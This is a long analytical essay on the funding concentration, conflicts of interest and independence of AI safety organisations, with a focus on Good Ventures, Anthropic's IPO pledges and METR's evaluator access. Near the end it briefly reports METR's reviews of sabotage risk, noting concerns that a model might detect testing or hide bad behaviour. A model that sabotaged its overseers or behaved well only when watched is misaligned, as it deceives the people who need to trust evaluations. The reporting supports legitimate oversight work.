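The result is therefore an upper limit, and the true value could be far lower. The two estimates from Forbes agree if the $500 million was the stake's value when Moskovitz gave it away. Investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion in February 2025, and 0.8% of that is $480 million. If the $500 million was instead its value in November 2025, the percentage must have been much smaller. By February 2026 the company was worth $380 billion, of which $500 million is 0.13%. At the May valuation, 0.13% would be about $1.3 billion.

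| Assumed share of Anthropic | At $965 billion (May 2026) | At $1.75 trillion (first day of trading) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | $1.3 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 0.8%, the upper limit | $7.7 billion | $14 billion |

The right-hand column is somewhat too high, because the new shares Anthropic sold in November reduced every earlier investor's percentage. Even so, the range is wide enough to change the argument. Good Ventures last reported $10.1 billion in assets. A stake of $2 billion would be an important investment among many, but one near the upper limit could be worth more than everything else the foundation holds. Good Ventures could settle the question by publishing the number of shares.

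Before the 2025 gift, a rise in Anthropic's value made Moskovitz richer, whereas now it enlarges a charitable fund that he and Tuna cannot lawfully spend on themselves. The gift removed the personal gain but not the conflict of interest, which can also arise from wanting an institution to flourish, especially among people who believe it saves lives.

Giving shares to charity can also separate the profit from the votes, so a statement that shares were donated doesn't establish who controls them. Dario Amodei can vote 4.6 million Anthropic shares that belong to donor-advised funds, accounts in which people set money aside for charity. The funds get the gains, worth about $450 million in total at the first day's close. These shares are a tiny fraction of the company and add little to his power as a founder.

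A foundation with this conflict could do more than disclose it. It could let people with no connection to Anthropic decide on any grant to an organisation that assesses the company, and publish that it had done so, or it could sell its shares. Before the listing, an early investor had to find a buyer privately or wait for an approved sale. Once any restrictions on early shareholders expire, the foundation will be able to sell on the open market.

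## How concentrated the funding and the collaboration are

To find out whether a whole field depends on a few people or donors, researchers draw a network, count its links and compare the result with what they would expect by chance or find in another field. A list of marriages, board seats and shareholdings cannot show this. Two computer scientists have done such a network analysis of co-authorship on AI safety papers. The published accounts of several nonprofits show how much of their money comes from their largest funder.

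### How to measure a network

One way to map the funding is to list the funders in one column and the organisations they fund in another, then draw a line for each grant. The result is a bipartite network, meaning that every line runs from one column to the other. Linking any two organisations that share a funder, and then erasing the funders, shows how the organisations connect. The same procedure works for directors and boards, or for researchers and papers.

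Density is the proportion of possible links that exist. A network of n organisations has n(n − 1)/2 possible links, so 20 organisations can have at most 190. If 38 of those links exist, the density is 20%.

Centrality measures how important a member is to a network, and it has several versions. Degree centrality counts a member's links. Betweenness centrality counts how many of the shortest routes between other members pass through that member. A researcher who has written one paper with each of two separate groups has few links but high betweenness, because the shortest routes between the groups pass through that person.

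These measures can badly mislead anyone who forgets how the links arose. Suppose one funder supports 20 organisations. Every pair of them shares a funder, so the map shows

20 × 19 / 2 = 190 links

and a density of 100%. The organisations look as closely connected as they could possibly be, yet their staff may never have met. The 190 links contain no more information than the 20 grants that produced them. If the funder doubled its grantees to 40, the number of links would rise to 780.

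Removing the largest funder from the map shows how much of the density depends on it. Suppose a second funder supports six of the 20 organisations and a third supports another four. Without the largest funder, those two produce 15 and 6 links, so the density falls from 100% to 11%, and ten organisations have no links. It is more important to remove the largest funder's grants from the organisations' budgets and see how many could still pay their staff.

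A map of funding needs to be compared with chance, even when it leaves out the largest funder. A researcher can randomly reassign the grants thousands of times, keeping the number of grants each funder makes and each organisation receives the same. If funders share many more recipients in the real data than in the random versions, something other than chance explains the overlap. It could be friendship, but it could also be a shared interest in the subject, the recipients' good reputation or nearby offices.

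Funders in ordinary philanthropy share recipients far more often than chance would predict. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) used American tax forms to trace 926,124 grants involving universities and research institutions, and found that two funders with one recipient in common were 135 times more likely to share another than two funders picked at random. In 2019, 113 foundations, about 40% of MIT's foundation donors, gave to both Harvard and MIT. About half of the money stayed in the donor's home state, compared with less than 5% in a random model.

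It would therefore be normal for AI safety donors to overlap 50 or 100 times more than chance. Comparing AI safety with another specialised cause, such as research on a rare disease, would be more informative than comparing it with chance. Shekhtman and colleagues also reduced the distortion from large funders when they used shared donors to predict future grants, by giving less weight to donors that supported many recipients. Two universities that share an obscure family foundation are more likely to have other donors in common than two that both receive money from the Gates Foundation.

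### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025), of Carnegie Mellon and Emory universities, measured how often AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. They narrowed these to 11,831 by searching for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias".

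The search returned many irrelevant papers. When the researchers tested it on papers they had labelled by hand, it wrongly classified 41% of unrelated papers as safety research and 56% as ethics research. They therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide from each title and abstract whether the paper was mainly about safety or ethics. Two people checked 120 of these decisions, and one agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113. The final set contained 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

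A paper counted as pure safety if all its matching terms came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed. The researchers labelled authors the same way, by adding up the scores of their papers. For the author network, they kept only the 4,564 people with at least two papers, which excluded 78% of authors. Of these, 1,233 had written only on safety, 1,003 only on ethics, and 2,328 on both.

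The main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. This is a measure of homophily, the tendency of people to link with others like themselves. If people in two camps of similar size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about half. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the camps counts once in the total but lowers the percentage for each camp.

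This result probably exaggerates the divide. Someone who has written only safety papers cannot have co-written a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers, because the joint paper would count for both. Every link across the divide must therefore involve a mixed author, someone who has written both kinds of paper. Mixed authors make up 51% of the network, so the 83.1% figure depends heavily on how the calculation treats them.

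Co-authors also inherit the same score from every paper they share, which gives them similar labels even if they didn't choose each other by subject. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, and found that it was very unlikely to be due to chance. But shuffling breaks the link between labels and papers, so the test does not correct for the inherited scores. A better test would shuffle the topics among papers and then recalculate each author's label.

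They also looked for people who connect the two camps. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers, and the best-connected 5% were on 88.1%. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figures barely fell, to 52.9% and 86.4%. This suggests that most of the dependence on a few people comes from how scientists at these conferences collaborate rather than from the gap between safety and ethics.

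Their own figures don't support their claim that the bridges are unusually fragile. After they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of routes through the top 5% fell by 37 percentage points, compared with 39 points with shuffled labels and 59 points in a network with randomly rewired links. The share for the top 1% dropped to zero after the first 100 removals in the real network and in both random versions.

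The distances between researchers bear more directly on whether AI safety is one close circle. Among pairs of safety researchers, 23.6% were connected by five or fewer co-authorship steps, compared with 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers and 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each camp. Safety researchers are therefore better connected than ethics researchers, but more than three quarters of safety pairs are at least six steps apart or not connected at all. Ethics researchers are also slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher, which is hard to reconcile with two sealed communities.

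The study covers a different population from the one Sacks and Bass accuse. Its safety terms include "explainability", "prompt injection" and "out-of-distribution", which bring in many academics with no connection to effective altruism. It found 9,634 authors who had written only on safety, many times the roughly 620 technical staff in the 2025 count of safety organisations. It also left out preprints, journal articles and company reports, so it missed much of what the safety nonprofits publish. It lacked the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences, because the conferences' records for that year were incomplete.

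Co-authorship also doesn't measure money or power. *Mind the Gap!* supports the academics' complaint that safety and ethics researchers work apart, although the ethics researchers are as insular as the safety researchers. It cannot show whether the same donors or directors connect the labs and the nonprofits. To find that out, a researcher would have to combine grant databases, tax forms and lists of board members, as Shekhtman and colleagues did for grants, and then run the same calculation for a comparable field. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of donors and groups could be a starting point.

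### How many funders a field really has

A count of donors exaggerates how many an organisation can rely on, because most give very little. A common correction is to square each donor's share of the money, add the squares and divide one by the total. The result is the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. If four funders provide 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of a budget, the effective number is

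1 / (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 1 / 0.42 ≈ 2.4

so the four funders are about as concentrated as 2.4 equal ones. If each gave 25%, the effective number would be four.

By this measure, two of the field's best-known nonprofits each have barely more than one funder. The table treats Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures as one funder because Coefficient Giving recommends most of Good Ventures' grants. The totals and shares come from adding up the donations listed in MATS's *Financial Transparency* and Epoch AI's *Funders*.

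| Recipient and period | Cash donations | From Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | $6.2 million | 65% | 2.1 |
| MATS, 2025 | $20.9 million | 96% | 1.1 |
| Epoch AI, June 2022 to October 2026 | $50.1 million | 96% | 1.1 |

MATS, the training programme, became much more dependent on its main funder, Coefficient Giving, as it grew. Its other donors gave about $2.2 million in 2024 and $880,000 in 2025. Most of the 2024 sum came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had previously handled MATS's finances, so some of it may have been older money moving to a new account. Coefficient Giving provided 96% of MATS's donations in 2025, and without it MATS could hardly have continued at a similar size.

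Epoch AI is less dependent on one donor than the table suggests. Its list of donors leaves out gifts under $70,000 and gives no amount for a grant from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. It also earns money from contracts, whose value it does not publish, and has worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, the British government and several investment firms. Even so, a single Coefficient Giving grant in October 2026 was worth $22.7 million, ten times what all the other listed donors had given since 2022. The contracts also make Epoch AI more dependent on companies whose models it measures, and it invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks.

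These two may not be typical of nonprofits in the field. The Substack article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the Center for AI Safety, which organised a widely signed statement on the risk of extinction, got nearly half of its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023. METR has deliberately looked for donors outside this circle. A fair survey would cover every organisation in the field, including those that Coefficient Giving turned down.

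Coefficient Giving's share of the whole field is much less certain. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts it at 30% to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research, or about $336 million since 2017. But elsewhere the article describes the same $336 million as the funder's total giving to all causes since 2011, which is far too low. AlgorithmWatch used the figure for alignment research alone.

The estimate also conflicts with Coefficient Giving's own numbers. If $336 million is 30% to 40% of the total, the field received between $840 million and $1.1 billion from 2017 onwards. Yet Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate philanthropy implies that donors gave AI safety roughly $450 million to $750 million in 2024 alone. The 30% to 40% figure is therefore a rough guess, probably about one part of the field. Coefficient Giving's grants have also grown. The same article cites a May 2026 job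 advertisement in which the funder said it expected to make about $1 billion in grants that year, but does not make clear how much of this was for AI.

### What dependence on one funder does

Redwood Research's tax filings show how unstable funding from a few large donors can be. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood kept working by spending its savings, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. The filing does not name the donors or explain the drop in revenue. American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it, so timing may explain part of the drop. But an organisation whose income arrives in a few large payments has a strong reason to stay on good terms with its donors.

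Concentrated funding also affects applicants without a grant. The founder of Coordinal Research, which built software for AI safety researchers, closed it in 2026 and complained that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient Giving had declined his request for $1 million. He also said that frontier labs had released features similar to Coordinal's, which gave the funder an ordinary reason to refuse. If the field had several large donors, he could at least have asked another one to judge whether the tools were still useful.

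Coefficient Giving has begun to create organisations as well as choose among applicants. Its staff look for gaps in the field, recruit founders and help them start projects. This may be the quickest way to get neglected work done, but one funder's view of what is missing then determines which new groups exist.

A single donor's preferences can affect a whole field. In 2024 Good Ventures, which is funded by one couple, withdrew from some of the causes that Open Philanthropy had been funding on its behalf. It was also reluctant to fund some right-of-centre AI advocacy. Even when Open Philanthropy's staff thought well of a project in one of these areas, they had to find someone else to pay for it.

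Donors tend to keep funding the same recipients, which makes this kind of dependence hard to reverse. Shekhtman and colleagues found that 69% of grants to scientific institutions were followed by another from the same donor a year later. Once a donor had supported a recipient for seven years, the chance of another grant the next year was nearly 90%. Coefficient Giving's long support of Epoch AI is normal by this standard. Newer donors would have to give a great deal to catch up.

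There are other sources of money. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* credits the Survival and Flourishing Fund with $150 million since 2019 and Longview Philanthropy with $198 million for reducing AI risk. Together those sums exceed $336 million, though they cover different periods and may include some of the same gifts. Transformer also lists the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project among the organisations that advise wealthy people on AI safety donations. The US National Science Foundation has run a $10.9 million AI safety programme, but in partnership with Open Philanthropy.

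Coefficient Giving now also raises money from other donors. It told Transformer that it had raised more than $300 million from them in recent years for global health and wellbeing, so this fundraising has done less for AI safety than the total suggests.

Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in Anthropic, may have the same financial interest as Good Ventures. He provides most of the funding for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. Anthropic consistently comes first in SaferAI's ratings. However, *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to 1.7 out of 5, and describes SaferAI's published criticisms as specific and substantial. The lower scores are evidence against the idea that Tallinn bought a favourable rating, but he still has an interest in the result.

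### The founders' pledge at the current share price

Anthropic's employees and founders could soon give more than all of these donors. The figure of $37.8 billion for the founders' pledge, which the Bull Moose Project used in its total, comes from a calculation by Transformer early in 2026. It assumed that each of the seven founders owned 1.8% of a company worth $380 billion and would give away 80% of that stake:

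7 × 0.018 × $380 billion × 0.8 ≈ $38 billion

Transformer's slightly lower total results from rounding each founder's gift to $5.4 billion.

Anthropic's stock market filing allows a better estimate based on actual shares. The founders together held about 1.69 billion, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. They then sold more than 23 million of them in the offering, according to KRCU's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). That leaves about 1.667 billion. The shares closed at $121.04 on 3 December 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start*, so the pledge was then worth

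1.667 billion × $121.04 × 0.8 ≈ $161 billion

or more than four times the earlier figure.

| Price used | Per share | Value of the 80% pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Last private funding round, mid-2026 | $58.90 | $80 billion |
| Lowest price after listing, 25 November | $73.85 | $98 billion |
| Offer price, 18 November | $83 | $112 billion |
| Close on 3 December | $121.04 | $161 billion |

The private-round and offer-price rows use the founders' holdings before they sold any shares. The Free Press Journal's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth* describes a small number of stock options and shares due to vest within 60 days of the end of September, and all four rows include them. The calculation ignores the cost of exercising the options and assumes the founders could sell at the market price, though sales on this scale would probably lower the price.

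Counting shares avoids confusion about Anthropic's value. On 3 December, CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* valued the company at roughly $1.63 trillion, and ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) valued it at nearly $2.2 trillion. The larger figure roughly matches the share price multiplied by a share count that includes stock options and other shares not yet issued. Multiplying the founders' old 1.8% stakes by $2.2 trillion would overstate their pledge by about $60 billion.

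Nobody can compel the founders to give any of the money they have pledged. The filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not decided when or to whom they will give, and restrictions on selling their shares could last up to a year from the offering. Dario Amodei has linked the pledge to the danger of extreme wealth inequality, so much of the money may go to causes other than AI safety. The historian Benjamin Soskis, quoted in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

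If the founders do give the shares away, they can still keep control of the company. According to Sataua, each founder retains a say over the founders' special voting share if he or she keeps at least 2% of the ordinary shares he or she owned at the offering.

### Donations from employees

Employees' donations may reach AI safety groups sooner. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme for donating their shares. Canelakes reports that for each share pledged, the company adds three if the employee is longer-serving and one if the employee is newer. TechCrunch estimated, at about $95 a share, that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add $53 billion. At the closing price on 3 December, those sums would be about $29 billion and $68 billion. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will put their shares in donor-advised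 funds, which have no deadline for passing the money on to charities.

TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that much of this money would go to groups associated with effective altruism and AI safety, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. If employees directed even 1% of the combined $97 billion to AI safety each year, the field would receive almost $1 billion, more than philanthropists appear to have given it in all of 2024.

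Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $102 billion at the same price, into a company-owned Public Benefit Fund. The fund's stated aims include spreading the benefits of AI and helping workers affected by it. Anthropic has not yet fully explained how it will govern the fund. Anthropic may add another 2% of its shares each time its value rises by half above a set baseline. Canelakes puts the next threshold at about $124.50 a share, slightly above the price on 3 December.

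The employees' money could make safety nonprofits much less dependent on Coefficient Giving. A group that lost a grant could approach hundreds of other donors, some of whom might want to fund the work that the largest funder disliked. By the formula for effective funders, a thousand employees who each gave $1 million would count as a thousand separate sources. But a fall in Anthropic's share price would shrink all their gifts at once, along with the value of Good Ventures' stake. A nonprofit with many of these donors would therefore still depend on one company, even when its own findings might lower that company's share price.

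## Whether METR can assess Anthropic independently

METR's policy is not to accept donations from employees of frontier labs, or donations that they direct, so it will receive none of the money that Anthropic's employees are about to donate. It also takes no payment for its risk assessments. But METR has closer access to Anthropic than any other outside evaluator, and some of its staff have old ties to people who shaped Anthropic's safety policies. If such ties compromise anyone's judgement of a lab, the effect should be easiest to find at METR.

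### Where METR's money comes from

METR started in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project within the Alignment Research Center. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that its founder, Beth Barnes, had just left OpenAI, where she says she was one of the most openly critical employees. By one online commenter's count, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center that year. The money went to the parent organisation, so METR's share is unclear.

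METR received its first large award in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organiser TED. The award funded a project called Canary. METR now lists more than a dozen donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Britain's AI Security Institute also supports it, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice.

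In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*. Donors may spread the money over several years, but METR is clearly not short of funds. So far, this counts against the forum essay's prediction that METR's budget would grow more slowly over five years than the budgets of evaluators closer to Anthropic.

Kevin Bass claims that METR gets its funding from Anthropic stock. For that to be true, Good Ventures would have to supply much of METR's budget and get the money by selling its Anthropic shares. METR's donor list names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures received its shares in early 2025, so it cannot have used them to fund the 2022 grants, and it could not sell them on the open market until Anthropic's listing in November 2026. A foundation that expects its shares to rise sharply may give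 more before it can sell them, but that is a much weaker link than the one Bass describes.

The donor list does show a connection to another Anthropic investor, Jaan Tallinn, who led the company's first funding round. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's wealth. METR also takes money from pooled funds, including Longview's, which combine gifts from many people. Lab employees' money could in principle reach METR that way unless the fund keeps it separate.

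The list gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how much METR depends on any one donor. The effective number of funders was 1.1 for both MATS and Epoch AI, but for METR it could be anywhere from about one to more than ten.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), the writer SE Gyges claimed more specifically that $10 million reached METR from Coefficient Giving through the RAND Corporation. METR's list doesn't mention RAND either, but it ends with "many others", so the omission proves little. Confirming the claim would require both RAND's tax filings and the terms of Coefficient Giving's grants to RAND. The filings could show a payment to METR, since American nonprofits must report their larger grants to other organisations. But RAND was METR's partner in the Canary project, so such a payment could also have come from the Audacious Project's donors. Only the grant terms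 could show that Coefficient Giving's money was meant for METR.

Even if Gyges is right, $10 million is about a seventh of what METR raised in the six months to August 2026. Losing it would hurt METR, which could probably still survive. How the money reached METR would matter more than the amount, because readers cannot allow for a donor they don't know about. METR has reason to keep some things secret, since it handles the labs' confidential information. But its confidentiality policy also covers funding and its relationships with labs (METR, 2026), so outsiders have to trust that METR discloses the ties that matter.

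The labs do give METR one thing of value. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided free model access and tokens, the units in which they charge for use, according to METR's *Featured Research*. An evaluator can hardly test a model without using it, and paying full price would send donors' money to the labs. But METR also uses the free tokens for its own research and engineering, so they are partly a subsidy. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out operational dependence on the company. Getting tokens from several competing labs makes METR less dependent on Anthropic, and METR could remove most of the remaining doubt by paying for the tokens it uses outside evaluations.

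### Social ties and the rules for auditors

METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, which gave it an unusually direct link to Anthropic. For part of 2023, while ARC Evals was running pilot tests of Claude, the centre's founder, Paul Christiano, was also one of Anthropic's trustees, who had a role in choosing the company's directors. METR became independent in December 2023, and Christiano had stopped being a trustee by March 2025.

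Christiano's wife, Ajeya Cotra, now works on METR's technical staff. She used to work with Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. METR has since had to judge whether Anthropic had reached one of the company's own warning thresholds.

People disagree about how much the rest of METR's staff come from the same circle. In an online exchange, a METR employee involved in hiring said that only two or three colleagues had worked full-time in technical AI safety before joining. Another participant recognised about half the names on the staff list as people who had been around the field for four to eight years. They could both be right, since someone can attend the conferences and know everyone for years while working elsewhere. The second description is more relevant to judging social ties.

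Financial auditors have faced the same problem for much longer. American rules forbid an accounting firm, the people who work on an audit, and those people's spouses and dependants from owning shares in the audited company. The firm also loses its independence if a close relative of someone on the audit has a job with influence over the company's accounts. The partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years. The rules do not ban ordinary friendships, but they do require that a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement.

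METR summarises its policy as reducing or disclosing conflicts, which is much less specific. By the auditors' standard, Christiano's former seat would probably not keep Cotra off an assessment of Anthropic today, but her friendships would still fall under the general test. The simplest precaution would be to publish, with each assessment, which staff worked on it and which of them have close friends, relatives or former managers at the lab.

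| | Auditor of an American listed company | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Fees from the company | Donations, a European contract and free use of models | Market-rate fees for evaluations |
| Conflicts of interest | Legal bans, including on shares | Reduce them or disclose them | Anyone with a financial interest steps aside |
| Standard to check against | Detailed accounting rules | None settled | None settled |
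| Who checks the checker | A regulator and the courts | Critics and other researchers | Critics and other researchers |

The lack of a settled standard may be a bigger weakness than the friendships. An auditor checks a company's accounts against rules that other accountants know, so a second auditor can often tell whether the first was too lenient. Nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether an AI company is about to lose control of its models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because the science is young and companies don't make standard claims that anyone could cleanly check. She wrote in her own name, not METR's. METR had made a related point when it said that nobody should regard its early, informal pilots with GPT-4 and Claude as audits.

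If the standard is partly an AI evaluator's own judgement, the evaluator's social ties matter more than an accountant's would. An accountant who wanted to help a friend would have to break a published rule, whereas an AI evaluator might only have to give slightly more weight to the reassuring evidence, perhaps without noticing.

### Whether labs should pay their evaluators

Apollo Research, another evaluator, takes the opposite view from METR on payment. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should model itself on larger, established industries and that evaluators deserve fair pay. Apollo generally asks the companies it works for to pay the market rate, but it refuses any fee that depends on the result and takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

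Charging labs for evaluations has some advantages. A lab that pays for an evaluation has a contract, a budget and a reason to cooperate, and the evaluator can hire more people as demand grows without persuading a philanthropist. Fees also free an evaluator from relying on donors, who may have opinions about AI or own shares in AI companies. An evaluator funded by donors who fear AI has some reason to find frightening results.

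A lab that pays its evaluator can choose a more agreeable one next time. Apollo's ban on contingent fees stops a lab from paying for a particular answer, but the lab can still decline to renew the contract. Accounting firms have the same problem, which is one reason they operate under so many rules, and auditors still miss frauds. Few labs are large enough to need this service, so a paid evaluator could depend heavily on two or three clients.

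METR refuses fees, which removes that incentive, but it still has a similar one because a lab can also withdraw access. METR's reputation, and probably its appeal to donors, depends partly on seeing things that other outsiders cannot. An evaluator would avoid both problems if its income came from a levy on all the labs and a public body decided which evaluator examined which lab. No such arrangement exists in AI yet.

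### Six METR employees inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR employees roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. The METR team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

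Publication was the hardest part of the negotiations. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access.

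Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with them as long as it doesn't reveal the missing information. Anthropic is building three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier.
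- Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public.
- METR has the third tier to itself, with employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

The tiers are a sensible way to build trust, but they also let Anthropic decide which evaluators see the most. A first-tier evaluator that hopes for promotion has a reason to be agreeable. Reuters reported that Anthropic would consider expanding SecureBio's access after its current review. Publishing the conditions for promotion in advance would be safer, because an evaluator could then show it had met them.

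Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners at the largest banks. The comparison is accurate about daily access. People who work at a company every day can notice changes of plan that no written report would mention, and they can ask follow-up questions before a decision is final. In that respect, METR's team is much better placed than an evaluator who receives a finished model a week before release.

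But bank examiners work for a government agency that can fine a bank or restrict its business, and the bank can neither choose nor dismiss them. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and cannot order the company to do anything. METR does have the advantage that it can tell the public what it concluded, while examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential. Publicity is METR's only sanction, so limits on publication matter more for METR than they would for a regulator.

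"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get teams of examiners who rotate and follow decades of established practice. Krell expects six people with employee-level access to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents, leaving some things unreviewed. He still prefers the arrangement to having none. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week.

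Rotation would also help with the danger James Kwak identified in banking, where examiners came to see themselves as part of the company they oversaw. METR's team may start with friends at Anthropic and will make more over months of working there. METR could limit each person's stay and have colleagues who never worked at Anthropic review the drafts. It could also impose a waiting period when someone moves directly between METR and a lab, as the auditing rules do for some senior jobs.

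### METR's verdicts on Anthropic, from October 2025 to May 2026

METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025. The report dealt with sabotage, the danger that a model might deliberately undermine the people using or overseeing it. METR relied partly on non-public evidence from Anthropic: existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review, though it thought the exercise was much closer than earlier ones to the rigorous scrutiny it wanted.

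In March 2026 METR published a review of the February and March versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found the evidence generally clear, with some exceptions. According to an automated summary by PulseAugur, METR agreed that the risk was low but asked for deeper analysis. METR reportedly worried that the model might notice when it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour less reassuring, and that some bad behaviour might have gone undetected.

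METR was harsher in May about a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. One section covered automated research and development (R&D), the use of AI to build better AI. This is a safety concern because a model that speeds up research could help produce its successor before people have finished checking it. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, but METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

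Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's employees used its models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also said that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's section relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence.

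METR rejected the link between the evidence and the conclusion, which is the most important part of a risk report. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic could have called the section broadly sound and suggested improvements. But the criticism had few consequences for Anthropic, since no rule required it to do anything in response, and METR's verdict is not known to have delayed a Claude model.

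### The assessment of November 2026

METR returned to the same question with much better access. From 12 August to 29 October it examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. On 5 November it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This work was separate from the embedded arrangement and had different terms.

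METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate had risen 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered that number very uncertain.

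Anthropic had earlier published a lower figure, 1.7 times, with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders who looked only at public models would have missed part of the change, which is a good argument for giving evaluators access to unreleased ones.

METR also discounted some evidence that would have made its findings more dramatic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual productivity differs from a whole company's progress. In May it had made similar objections to a survey that Anthropic had cited in its own defence. METR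 therefore applied the same standard whether the answers favoured Anthropic or pointed towards danger, which is hard to explain by either loyalty to Anthropic or a bias towards alarm.

The findings also went against expectations inside METR. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who works there, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. They changed their minds in response to the data, so they were at least not just repeating what they already believed.

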